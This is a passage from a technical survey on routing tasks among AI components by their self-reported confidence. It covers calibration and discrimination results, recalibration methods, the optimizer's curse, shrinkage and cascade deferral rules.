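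A lower average estimate can improve calibration without adding information, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones. For GPT they fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, and the AUROC did not improve. The gap was larger for Gemini (18 points on failures and 5 on successes) and Claude (16 and 8). This suggests that the bug hunt gave these two models new information, but neither difference was statistically significant.

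For GPT, statistically correcting the ordinary reviews reduced calibration error more than using bug-finding reviews. The correction, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that maps past reports to observed success rates. It cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews.

The correction did not improve discrimination, because it keeps the reports in the same order and so leaves the AUROC at 0.58. Since the reports separate successes from failures so poorly, most of the corrected figures must lie near 35%, GPT's average success rate, and they give a controller little more information than that average does.

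### Reports during the work

A reliable estimate halfway through a task would let the controller stop a failing attempt and give the task to another component. In the trial by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters, but this decline was of very little use for identifying failing attempts. Confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that went on to succeed and by 38 on those that failed.

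Between the first quarter and the halfway point, Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 because its average estimate had moved towards the true rate of 27%, but its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A controller that measured only calibration would have rated the reports as improving. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although its average estimate was still 67% at the last check.

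Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern in December 2025. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 software tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and asked for a new estimate each time the model ran a command or used another tool. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after the first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

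The working model made the estimates in that experiment, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent that read the record. This difference might explain why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other, but the models and tasks also differed.

Final reports can be much more informative on other kinds of work. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models in August 2026 on two sets of questions that require long web searches and one set of expert-level exam questions. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and none reached 0.70 at 90% of the way through.

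Agents on these tasks often change approach, so an early confidence estimate may refer to one that the agent later drops. At the last step, confidence was 15 points above its earlier average when the answer was right and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than stepping in midway.

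The gap between 0.85 here and 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished patches may be due to differences between the tasks. An agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in a question, but it cannot see the tests that a patch has to pass.

### Analysing repeated reports

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows that when several reports are collected per task, AUROC can be high for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Failed attempts often run longer, so late steps come disproportionately from failures. In three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86.

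Hathidara's remedy is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same step of the same task. This removes the advantage of position and also the effect of easy tasks, where reports are high and attempts usually succeed. An owner could make a similar comparison across components by taking the tasks that some components solved and others failed, and counting how often a component that solved a task had given a higher report than one that failed it. This is closer to the controller's decision than an AUROC computed for one component at a time.

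All the reports from one attempt share a single outcome, so 100 attempts with 30 reports each provide 100 outcomes, not 3,000. Treating every report as a separate observation makes confidence intervals too narrow. Pan and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole runs.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a controller also cannot calculate a component's chance of finishing a task by simply multiplying its confidence in each step. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per task, reports 95% confidence in each, and gets 95% of its steps right, so its step reports are perfectly calibrated. It completes about 60% of tasks without an error if its errors are independent (0.95^10), but up to 95% if all the errors fall in the same few attempts.

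Lin and colleagues found in August 2026 that errors depend on one another in real agent runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did. Combining reports from all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Experience, selection and debate

Components might learn to assess themselves better by seeing their own results. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine coding contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it solved the task and losing $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

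Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, accepting about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. All the models made sensible decisions given their own estimates, so the losses came from estimates that were too high. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious overall, and their AUROC hardly changed. This helps a controller about as much as subtracting a fixed amount from every report would.

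Selecting the best performers does not necessarily improve the reports either. Pan and colleagues examined this in September 2026 with Contexto, a word game that ranks every guess by how close its meaning is to that of a hidden word. In most of their runs, a language model proposed words, an evolutionary search kept the five best candidates, and the model produced variations on them. With each proposal, the model stated the chance that the word would rank in the top 100. The 200 runs produced 12,249 reports, of which 11,976 could be graded exactly using the game's rankings.

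| Model in the evolutionary search | Average report | Reached top 100 | ECE (median run) | AUROC (median run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The models overstated their chances of success by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. Gemma had the worst calibration but the best discrimination, so an owner choosing among these models by expected calibration error (ECE) would have rejected the one with the most useful reports.

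Selection improved the search. On one hidden word, all five runs succeeded when the search kept the best candidates, compared with one of five when it kept candidates at random. However, across 1,214 rounds of selection, Pan and colleagues found no sign that the surviving candidates had more accurate reports than the discarded ones, or that accuracy passed from one generation to the next. Candidates survived because they guessed well, and accurate reports didn't help them survive. The same may well be true for a controller that drops components with poor results.

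The models also gave a written reason for each proposal, and the search passed these reasons on to the next generation. Replacing them with unrelated text, filler or nothing in 754 replayed steps made no detectable difference to the guesses.

Discussion among components can make their confidence less informative. Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied debates among open-weight models in October 2026 (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*). The agents first answered alone, then saw one another's answers, confidence and explanations for up to four more rounds. Average confidence rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one.

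By the final round, average confidence was 89.3% for wrong answers and 93.1% for right ones. Subtracting the increases from these averages suggests that the gap had shrunk from about 9 points to about 4. A controller that uses debate should therefore record each component's confidence before the components see each other's answers.

### Differences between models and types of task

An owner needs to test each new version of a component, because a newer model's self-assessments may not be more accurate. On 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but they found no such trend among the GPT or Llama models.

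Repeated attempts at the same task show especially clearly how much models differ in the accuracy of their forecasts. In *Blind Spots*, published in October 2026, each model attempted every command-line task 32 times. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell. The average overestimate grew to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 24 for Tmax-9B and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B.

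Strong models can understate their chances of success on easy tasks. In September 2026, Sánchez gave six models a quiz that required reading charts and tables.

| Model | Average report | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

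A controller that compared the average reports would prefer Gemini-3.1-Pro to Fable 5, although Fable 5 was right more often by 13 points.

GPT-5.6-sol's average reported confidence was within a point of its accuracy on this quiz, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, from the same generation of OpenAI models, was overconfident by 51 points on the open conjectures. If an owner subtracted those 51 points, measured on research mathematics, from GPT-5.6-sol's reports on charts, the average would fall from 98% to 47%, even though the model gets 97% of the answers right.

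## Correcting the reports before comparing them

Before comparing the components' reports, the controller can use the record from a trial to convert each component's reports into success rates, which is called recalibration. If a component solved 55% of the Python bugs that it rated at about 90%, the controller treats its next 90% rating on a Python bug as 55%.

Recalibration removes errors that stay the same over many tasks. The controller also has to correct for the error it adds by picking the highest report, because the component it picks is often the one whose report happened to be furthest above the truth on that task.

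### Histogram binning and Platt scaling

Histogram binning is the simplest way to recalibrate:

1. Collect one component's past reports on one type of task, with the outcomes.
2. Sort the reports into groups by level.
3. Compute the share of tasks the component solved in each group.
4. Replace each new report with the share for its group.

Suppose components C and D have each attempted 100 Python bugs.

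| Raw report | C's record | Corrected report for C | D's record | Corrected report for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 8 of 40 | 20% | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| 80–100% | 33 of 60 | 55% | 54 of 60 | 90% |

On a new bug, C reports 90% and D reports 75%. The corrected figures are 55% for C and 70% for D, so the controller assigns the bug to D.

Binning treats a report of 81% and one of 99% alike. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It converts a report c to log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and then computes:

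corrected report = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × logit(c) + b))

The owner fits a and b by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The slope a stretches or shrinks the differences between reports, and b moves all the reports up or down. With a = 0.6 and b = −1, a report of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and 0.6 × 2.20 − 1 = 0.32, which converts back to 58%. A report of 75% becomes 42%, and one of 99% becomes 85%.

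If the slope a is positive, the correction keeps each component's own reports in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted the curve to 22 combinations of model and task, and the slope was positive every time. Reports from different components can still change order, as they did for C and D, because each component has its own curve.

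Two related methods, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, are also common. Isotonic regression fits a step function, as binning does, but it uses the data to place the steps and never maps a higher report to a lower success rate. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the offset b. It can move reports towards 50% but not past it, so it cannot correct the reports of a component that solves 30% of the tasks it rates at 80%.

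This limit shows in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which corrected the stated confidence of a small Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.57 before correction, 0.30 after temperature scaling, 0.15 after binning and 0.01 after Platt scaling. On MMLU, binning raised the ECE from 0.18 to 0.23, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.03. By contrast, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used larger training sets and found Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression about equally good.

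Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice when the record is short, since it estimates only two numbers. Binning needs enough tasks in every group. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten per group, which is still few. If the true success rate is 60%, the share solved among ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Whichever method the owner picks, they have to test it on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

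### A separate correction for each component and type of task

A controller can compare different kinds of self-report if it corrects each kind separately. *Auto-Fill* (2026) describes a system that uses three specialist models to fill in missing values in tables. One takes its confidence from token probabilities, another states a probability in words, and the third runs code and measures the code's accuracy. The system fits an isotonic correction for each specialist before it chooses among them.

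The type of task matters because a model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found both in one experiment, which varied how many years off an answer could be and still count as right. With a 20-year margin, models reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. With the narrowest margin, they reported 34.2% confidence, which was higher than their accuracy.

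A correction fitted on one type of task can overcorrect on another. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models in several languages. A temperature fitted on English questions left the models 2.1 points underconfident in other languages. Fitting a separate temperature for each language, with 500 questions each, lowered ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections for mathematics questions also transferred unevenly between datasets and between models.

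A correction fitted on unrepresentative data can make confidence scores less accurate than a rule of thumb would. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about company data. When its developers replaced a hand-weighted confidence score with a fitted one, the Brier score worsened from 0.25 to 0.34 in a test of only 37 replies. This happened because they had fitted the new score only on questions that had an answer, so it was never trained to give low confidence to a reply when the question called for clarification.

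Dividing tasks into finer types also leaves fewer past results for each type. An owner with 200 results for a component can fit one curve well, but splitting them among ten task types leaves an average of 20 per curve, which is too few for a good fit.

### The optimizer's curse

If a controller always picks the component with the highest report, that component will usually perform worse than it reported, even if no component is overconfident on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for managers who rank projects by estimated value. The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimate tends to have been overestimated.

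Suppose ten components each have a true success rate of 60% on a task, and their reports of that rate contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each component's reports average 60%, so each passes a check for overconfidence. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest report averages 60 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 75%, although the component that gave it succeeds only 60% of the time.

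The gap grows with the number of components. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three components and about two for 30. Adding components therefore makes the winning report look better even if the new ones are no better than the old.

In this example all ten components are equally good, so the controller loses nothing by its choice. The harm comes from its later decisions. If it estimates a 75% chance of success, it may skip a review or decline to pay for a stronger model, when it would have acted differently at 60%.

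True differences between the components reduce the gap, though less than Smith and Winkler first calculated. For three components with true success rates of 50%, 60% and 70% and the same errors of 10 points, their original figures imply that the selected component's report exceeds its true rate by 2.2 points on average. Their 2007 correction raises this to 5.4 points. The controller picks the best of the three 73% of the time.

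In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the curse in a language model that scores answers written by other models. Of the single answers it scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were right. When it picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each problem, only 78% of the winners in that range were right. Even after recalibration on single answers, the winners' scores were too high in 111 of 113 pairings of an answering model with a scoring model, with 16 candidates per problem. The scores came from a separate model, but a controller that picks the highest self-report makes the same kind of selection.

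### Shrinking the reports

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand, then ranking the options by the result. In a simple case, this moves every report part of the way towards the average.

Suppose true success rates vary between components with a standard deviation of 5 points around 60%, and reports add independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The controller reads a report R as:

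corrected report = 60 + w × (R − 60)

The weight w has to balance two errors. A low weight ignores real differences between components, and a high one lets through the errors in the reports. The average squared error of the corrected report is:

(1 − w)² × 5² + w² × 10²

This is smallest when w = 5² / (5² + 10²) = 25 / 125 = 0.2. The controller should therefore read a report of 80% as 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 64%.

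The same formula also corrects for the bias from selecting the highest report, with no further adjustment for the number of components. With ten such components and normally distributed errors, the highest report averages 77%. The formula corrects this to 63%, which matches the average true success rate of the selected components.

If every component has the same average and the same amount of error, shrinking the reports toward that average changes the forecasts but not the choice. The choice can change when some components' reports are more erratic than others'. Suppose components E and F both have a true chance of success that averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The errors in their reports have standard deviations of 5 points for E and 20 for F. E reports 68% and F reports 80%. E's report gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5, which gives a forecast of 64%. F's gets a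 weight of 25 / (25 + 400) = 0.06, which gives 61%, so E should get the task.

Without this correction, the controller selects erratic components too often. If ten components all have a true rate of 60%, nine have errors of 5 points and one has errors of 20, the erratic one makes the highest report on about 36% of tasks instead of 10%. When its report is low, it only loses that task, and when its report is high, it exceeds all the others. Constant overstatement can have an even larger effect. If all ten components have ordinary errors of 10 points and only one overstates its chances, by 15 points, the controller selects that one on about half the tasks. Recalibration can remove the constant 15 points, but dealing with the scatter requires shrinkage.

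The two standard deviations are hard to estimate. If true success rates varied by 10 points instead of 5, the weight would be 0.5 and the controller should read 80% as 70%, not 64%. One outcome doesn't show a component's true chance of success on a task, so the owner needs repeated attempts, like the 32 per task in *Blind Spots*, to separate real variation from error. Rough estimates may still be better than none. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shrinkage method tested at Meta reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

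Shrinkage also helps with short records. If a new component solves eight of its first ten tasks, its 80% success rate has a standard deviation of about 15 points from chance alone. If the true success rates of components average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the controller should expect the new one to solve about 62% of its tasks. Correction does not resolve near-ties, however. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. Correcting the winner's score removed much of the inflation, but the models remained hard to rank.

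The formula assumes that one component's report has no bearing on another's chance of being right. In practice the components face the same task, so low reports from some suggest that the task is hard. Zhuang and colleagues found that answers scored between 80% and 90% were right 98% of the time when the competing answers also scored well, but 76% of the time when the competing answers scored badly.

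Their solution is to fit the correction on winning answers. The owner runs the selection on past tasks, records which answer won and whether it was right, and fits the correction to these records, with the average score and the number of candidates as extra inputs. Before correction, confidence ranged from 12 points below accuracy to 21 points above it. This method, together with similar corrections for cascades and other pipelines, brought confidence to within 3 points of accuracy in all 184 settings. On unfamiliar datasets, confidence was still up to 6 points too high.

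*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives the same advice, based on a commercial system in which earlier stages filter the candidates for an auction. Expected calibration error rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, although nobody had changed the model. A correction fitted just before the auction cut the error by 60 to 71%. A new correction changes which candidates win, so the owner then has to check the fit again.

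### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has a different remedy for the same bias. Q-learning, one of its standard methods, estimates the value of each action in each situation. To update an estimate, it adds the reward it has just received to the highest estimate among the actions available next. That highest estimate is probably too high, and the error passes into the updated estimate.

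In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) showed how large these overestimates can get by simulating a roulette player who can make 170 different bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents per dollar on average, so the best action is to walk away, which is worth $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a common learning schedule, Q-learning valued every one-dollar bet at more than $22.

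Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experiences. When it updates A, it uses A to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from B:

target for A = reward + discount × B's value for the action that A ranks highest

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of value estimates, A and B. To update A, it chooses the action that A rates highest in the next state but uses B's estimate of that action's value, discounted so that later rewards count for less. It updates B the same way with the roles swapped. A lucky error in A can still get an action chosen, but B learned from different experiences, so there is no reason to expect the same error in B. In a roulette test, Double Q-learning's estimates approached the true values much faster than Q-learning's did.

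The method gives an unbiased estimate of the value of the action it chose, but that action may not be the best one available. Van Hasselt proves that the method therefore tends to underestimate the value of the best action whenever it might choose a worse one.

A controller's owner can apply the idea by splitting the past results in two, choosing a component using the first half and forecasting its success rate from the second. In the example of ten equal components, the component that did best on the first half would average 60% on the second. Asking a component for its confidence twice works much less well, because a model that overrates itself on a task is likely to do so both times.

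Even separate data may not be enough if the controller's model of its components has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated on past data and the analyst splits the sample, yet none of the promised gain is real. The model is linear but the true relationship is not, and the option that looks best lies where there are few data. A controller runs that risk when it sends a component tasks unlike those in the component's record.

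### Calibrated bids in Agora

*Agora* (Zhou et al., July 2026) uses an auction to test whether recalibration improves the final answers. The controller corrects each model's stated confidence in two stages before using it in the bid formula, p^γ − β × C.

The static stage groups tasks by the similarity of their text, fits an S-shaped curve for each group, and then applies histogram binning. It learns from public benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and images. A new kind of task gets the curve of the group it most resembles. The online stage applies a Platt curve to the result and adjusts the curve's two parameters after each task if a reliable check, such as a unit test, shows whether the work was correct. Otherwise the controller uses the static stage alone.

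The correction greatly improved the calibration of some models. ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.023 for Grok 4.1, but only from 0.182 to 0.100 for Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images.

To test whether the correction mattered, Zhou and colleagues ran the auction with and without it and compared both versions with the stronger single model. AIME is a mathematics competition, SciCode tests scientific programming, SPIQA contains questions about figures and tables in research papers, and MathVision contains mathematics problems with pictures.

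| Benchmark | Strong model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode, subproblems | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA, strict score | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used raw confidence. Overconfident models won steps they then got wrong. The correction improved the result on all five, which is good evidence that a controller should correct reports before using them in an auction.

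The AIME gain is the least secure. The test has 30 problems, so 93.3% means 28 correct answers and the raw auction's 90.0% means 27. A 95% interval around 28 out of 30 runs from about 79% to 98%, which includes the single model's 89.5%. That 89.5% also came from another organisation, Artificial Analysis, rather than from a run under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues treat AIME as a small-sample stress test.

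The MMLU-Pro result is more reliable because it covers 2,000 questions, but the auction does not account for the whole gain. Splitting questions into steps, without an auction, raised the strong model's score from 68.1% to 70.0%. The full system scored 71.9%, but it relied on online correction with the true answers, which a deployed controller would seldom have. Without that feedback it scored 70.7%, only 0.7 points more than splitting alone.

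On SciCode, the corrected auction matched the single model and scored one point below a cascade that passed a task to the stronger model when the weaker model's answers disagreed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened because the static stage was calibrated on competitive programming rather than scientific code. If so, the correction failed for the same reason that a correction calibrated on English fails on other languages.

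The auction worked best on SPIQA, because the two models had different strengths. Grok found the right figure or table 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen was better at the reasoning that followed. The auction sent 81% of the retrieval steps to Grok and about a third of the reasoning steps, the harder ones, to Qwen.

An external router can nearly match the corrected auction. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the corrected auction scored 54.3 on a measure of overlap with the right answer, while a router that picked a model by finding the most similar past question scored 54.1. The raw auction scored 51.4.

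### What correction cannot add

Recalibration adjusts a component's reports, but it cannot distinguish between two tasks that the component rates the same. In the trial by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration but not its discrimination.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, found the same with 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b proposed answers, and the controller chose the answer from the most confident copy. Average confidence was 79%, but accuracy was 52%. Isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.278 to 0.008, while AUROC stayed at 0.72.

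Correcting the reports is valuable if the controller has to decide whether an answer is good enough. With a cut-off of 70%, three quarters of the answers passed based on the raw reports, and 59% of those were right. Based on the corrected reports, 14% passed, and 91% of those were right. Correction helps little in choosing among the three copies. They are the same model, so the same increasing curve is applied to all their reports, and the highest report stays highest or tied for highest.

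With Gemma-4-31B in place of gpt-oss, choosing by the reports was worse than choosing at random. On the mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.44, and the most confident answer was right 36% of the time, compared with 47% for one picked at random. Correction reduced ECE to 0.001 but raised AUROC only to 0.53. Jiang and colleagues conclude that correcting the scale of the reports "cannot create a missing routing signal".

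On certain tasks, some strong models' stated confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six such models on identifying an author by age. For five, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong, although average confidence differed reliably from model to model.

Suppose a component solves 80% of bugs in well-known Python libraries and 40% in obscure ones, is given both equally often, and always reports a 90% chance of success. A correction fitted on all its bugs turns every report into 60%. The controller can get back to 80% and 40% by fitting a separate correction for each kind of library, but then it has learned the difference from the task and past results, as an external router would.

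## Deciding when to keep a task and when to pass it on

The commonest controller that relies on self-reports is a cascade, in which a cheap component tries every task first and the controller passes on those with low confidence:

1. Run the cheapest component and correct its reported confidence.
2. If the corrected figure clears that component's threshold, return its answer and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the next component and repeat the check.
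4. If a task reaches the last component, return that component's answer.

### Chow's rule

The classic way to set the threshold comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject the input when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when p is below 1 − c.

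If a rejection costs 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the choice depends only on which side of the cut-off p is on, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Errors in a corrected report are therefore harmless unless they move it across the cut-off.

In a cascade, a rejected task goes to another component, which also makes mistakes. Suppose a correct answer is worth $10, and the second component costs an extra $1.50 to run and solves 90% of tasks, however confident the first one was. The extra cost is 0.15 of the value of a correct answer, so the controller should keep tasks when the first component's confidence is at least 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives this threshold and notes that it does not depend on the first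 component. An owner can replace that component and keep the threshold, provided the new one is calibrated.

Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are miscalibrated. To deal with this, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. Recalibration serves the same purpose. In an example from *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Qwen2.5-14B gave 90% confidence in a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence. Recalibration lowered this to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%, so the controller deferred.

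### Comparing both components' chances

The threshold of 0.75 assumes that the second component is equally good at every task. Without that assumption, the controller has to compare the two components on the task at hand. Let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of success and c the extra cost of running the second. Keeping the task is worth p₁ on average, and passing it on is worth p₂ − c, so the controller should defer when:

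p₂ − p₁ > c

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that no deferral rule does better than passing a task on when the second component's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than a fixed penalty for deferring. Chow's rule, which passes a task on when the first component's chance of being right falls below a threshold, is the special case in which the second component is always right.

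Two tasks with an extra cost of 0.15 show how the comparison can differ from a threshold on the first component's confidence:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| First component's chance of success | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second component's chance of success | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Gain from deferring | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Best decision | Keep | Defer |
| Decision with a threshold of 0.6 | Defer | Keep |

The threshold leads to the wrong decision on both tasks. It yields 0.40 on A and 0.75 on B, or 1.15 in total, while the best decisions yield 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold high enough to defer B also defers A. Even if the first component's self-report is perfectly calibrated, the controller also needs an estimate of how well the second component would do on the same task.

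### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on confidence works as well as the best rule if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank tasks in the same order. The rankings match if the second component has the same chance of success on every task. They can also match if the same tasks are hard for both components. For example, if p₂ is always 0.5 + 0.5 × p₁, deferring raises the chance of success by 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5 and by 0.10 when p₁ is 0.8, so the tasks with the lowest confidence still gain the most from deferral.

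They describe three situations in which confidence alone can fail, and tested each with image classifiers:

- **The later model is a specialist.** The first model learned all the categories in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The second learned from all the dog pictures but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, taking the second model's confidence into account helped little. At 4% and 2% it helped considerably, because a cascade that looked only at the first model's confidence also sent the specialist pictures it could not classify.
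- **Some labels are random.** The researchers replaced the training labels of 10 or 25 of 100 categories with random ones. Neither model can do better than chance on such inputs, so deferring them wastes money, but low confidence in the first model makes a threshold defer them anyway.
- **The mix of tasks changes.** Both models trained on data in which some categories had 500 pictures and others 50, then faced a test with equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and the first model's confidence did not reflect this advantage.

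Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's output. This lets a controller decide without running the second model to check its confidence, which would take as much computation as deferring. The network beat the confidence threshold in all three situations, though it helped little when the second model was good at everything. It also overfit in one version of the dog experiment, doing well on its training data and poorly on new pictures.

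The model that receives a task can also be worse at it than the model that passed it on. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small model specialised in medical evidence, with a larger general model as the fallback. Passing the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

### Why good discrimination can still give poor deferral

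Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much a confidence score gains over deferring the same share of tasks at random. For two models, the average gain over all shares from none to all is:

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence predicts its own success, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence predicts the second model's success.

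Suppose the models are right 70% and 85% of the time and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If AUROC₂ is 0.7, the gain is 0.063 − 0.026, or about 3.8 percentage points. If AUROC₂ is 0.9, the gain falls to 1.2 points, because low confidence then mostly marks tasks that are hard for both models, and the second model often gets the deferred tasks wrong too.

Bouchard confirmed this with simulated confidence scores. The first model's AUROC stayed at 0.90 while its score shifted from reflecting the model's own errors to reflecting difficulty shared by all the models. The gain over random deferral fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU and from 3.9 to −1.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems. An owner who measures only how well a component predicts its own success would rate all these scores equally.

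### Predicting the larger model's success

*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) compares the small and large models by using a tiny proxy model to predict, from the question alone, how likely the large model is to answer correctly. The cascade uses Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the proxy has 86 million.

The proxy's training targets come from running the large model once on a sample of questions, grouping its answers by how uncertain it was, and measuring each group's accuracy. For the small model, the controller reads the probability of each possible answer at several layers inside the network and at the output. A classifier combines these probabilities with the proxy's estimate to predict whether the small model is wrong and the large one right. This makes the controller part cascade and part external router.

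They compared the new method with an ordinary threshold on the small model's highest answer probability. The table shows how many questions the new method had to pass on to match the accuracy of a threshold that passed on 40% of them.

| Multiple-choice dataset | Passed on | Total compute saved | Better with the proxy than without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 15.1% | 42.5% | No |
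| ARC Easy (science) | 30.7% | 15.9% | Yes |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 31.3% | 14.9% | Yes |
| MMLU | 29.6% | 17.8% | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.1% | 10.1% | No |

Warren and Dras describe the 42.5% as a reduction in deferrals, but in their results it is the reduction in total compute. Deferrals on BoolQ fell by 62%, from 40% of questions to 15.1%. Total compute fell by less because the small model still had to answer every question.

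The best result, on BoolQ, is also weak evidence that the proxy helps, because the method did slightly better there without it. The improvement came from reading the small model's inner layers, which requires access that an outside operator is unlikely to give. The proxy helped most on MMLU, where questions span many subjects and their wording is a better predictor of whether the large model will succeed.

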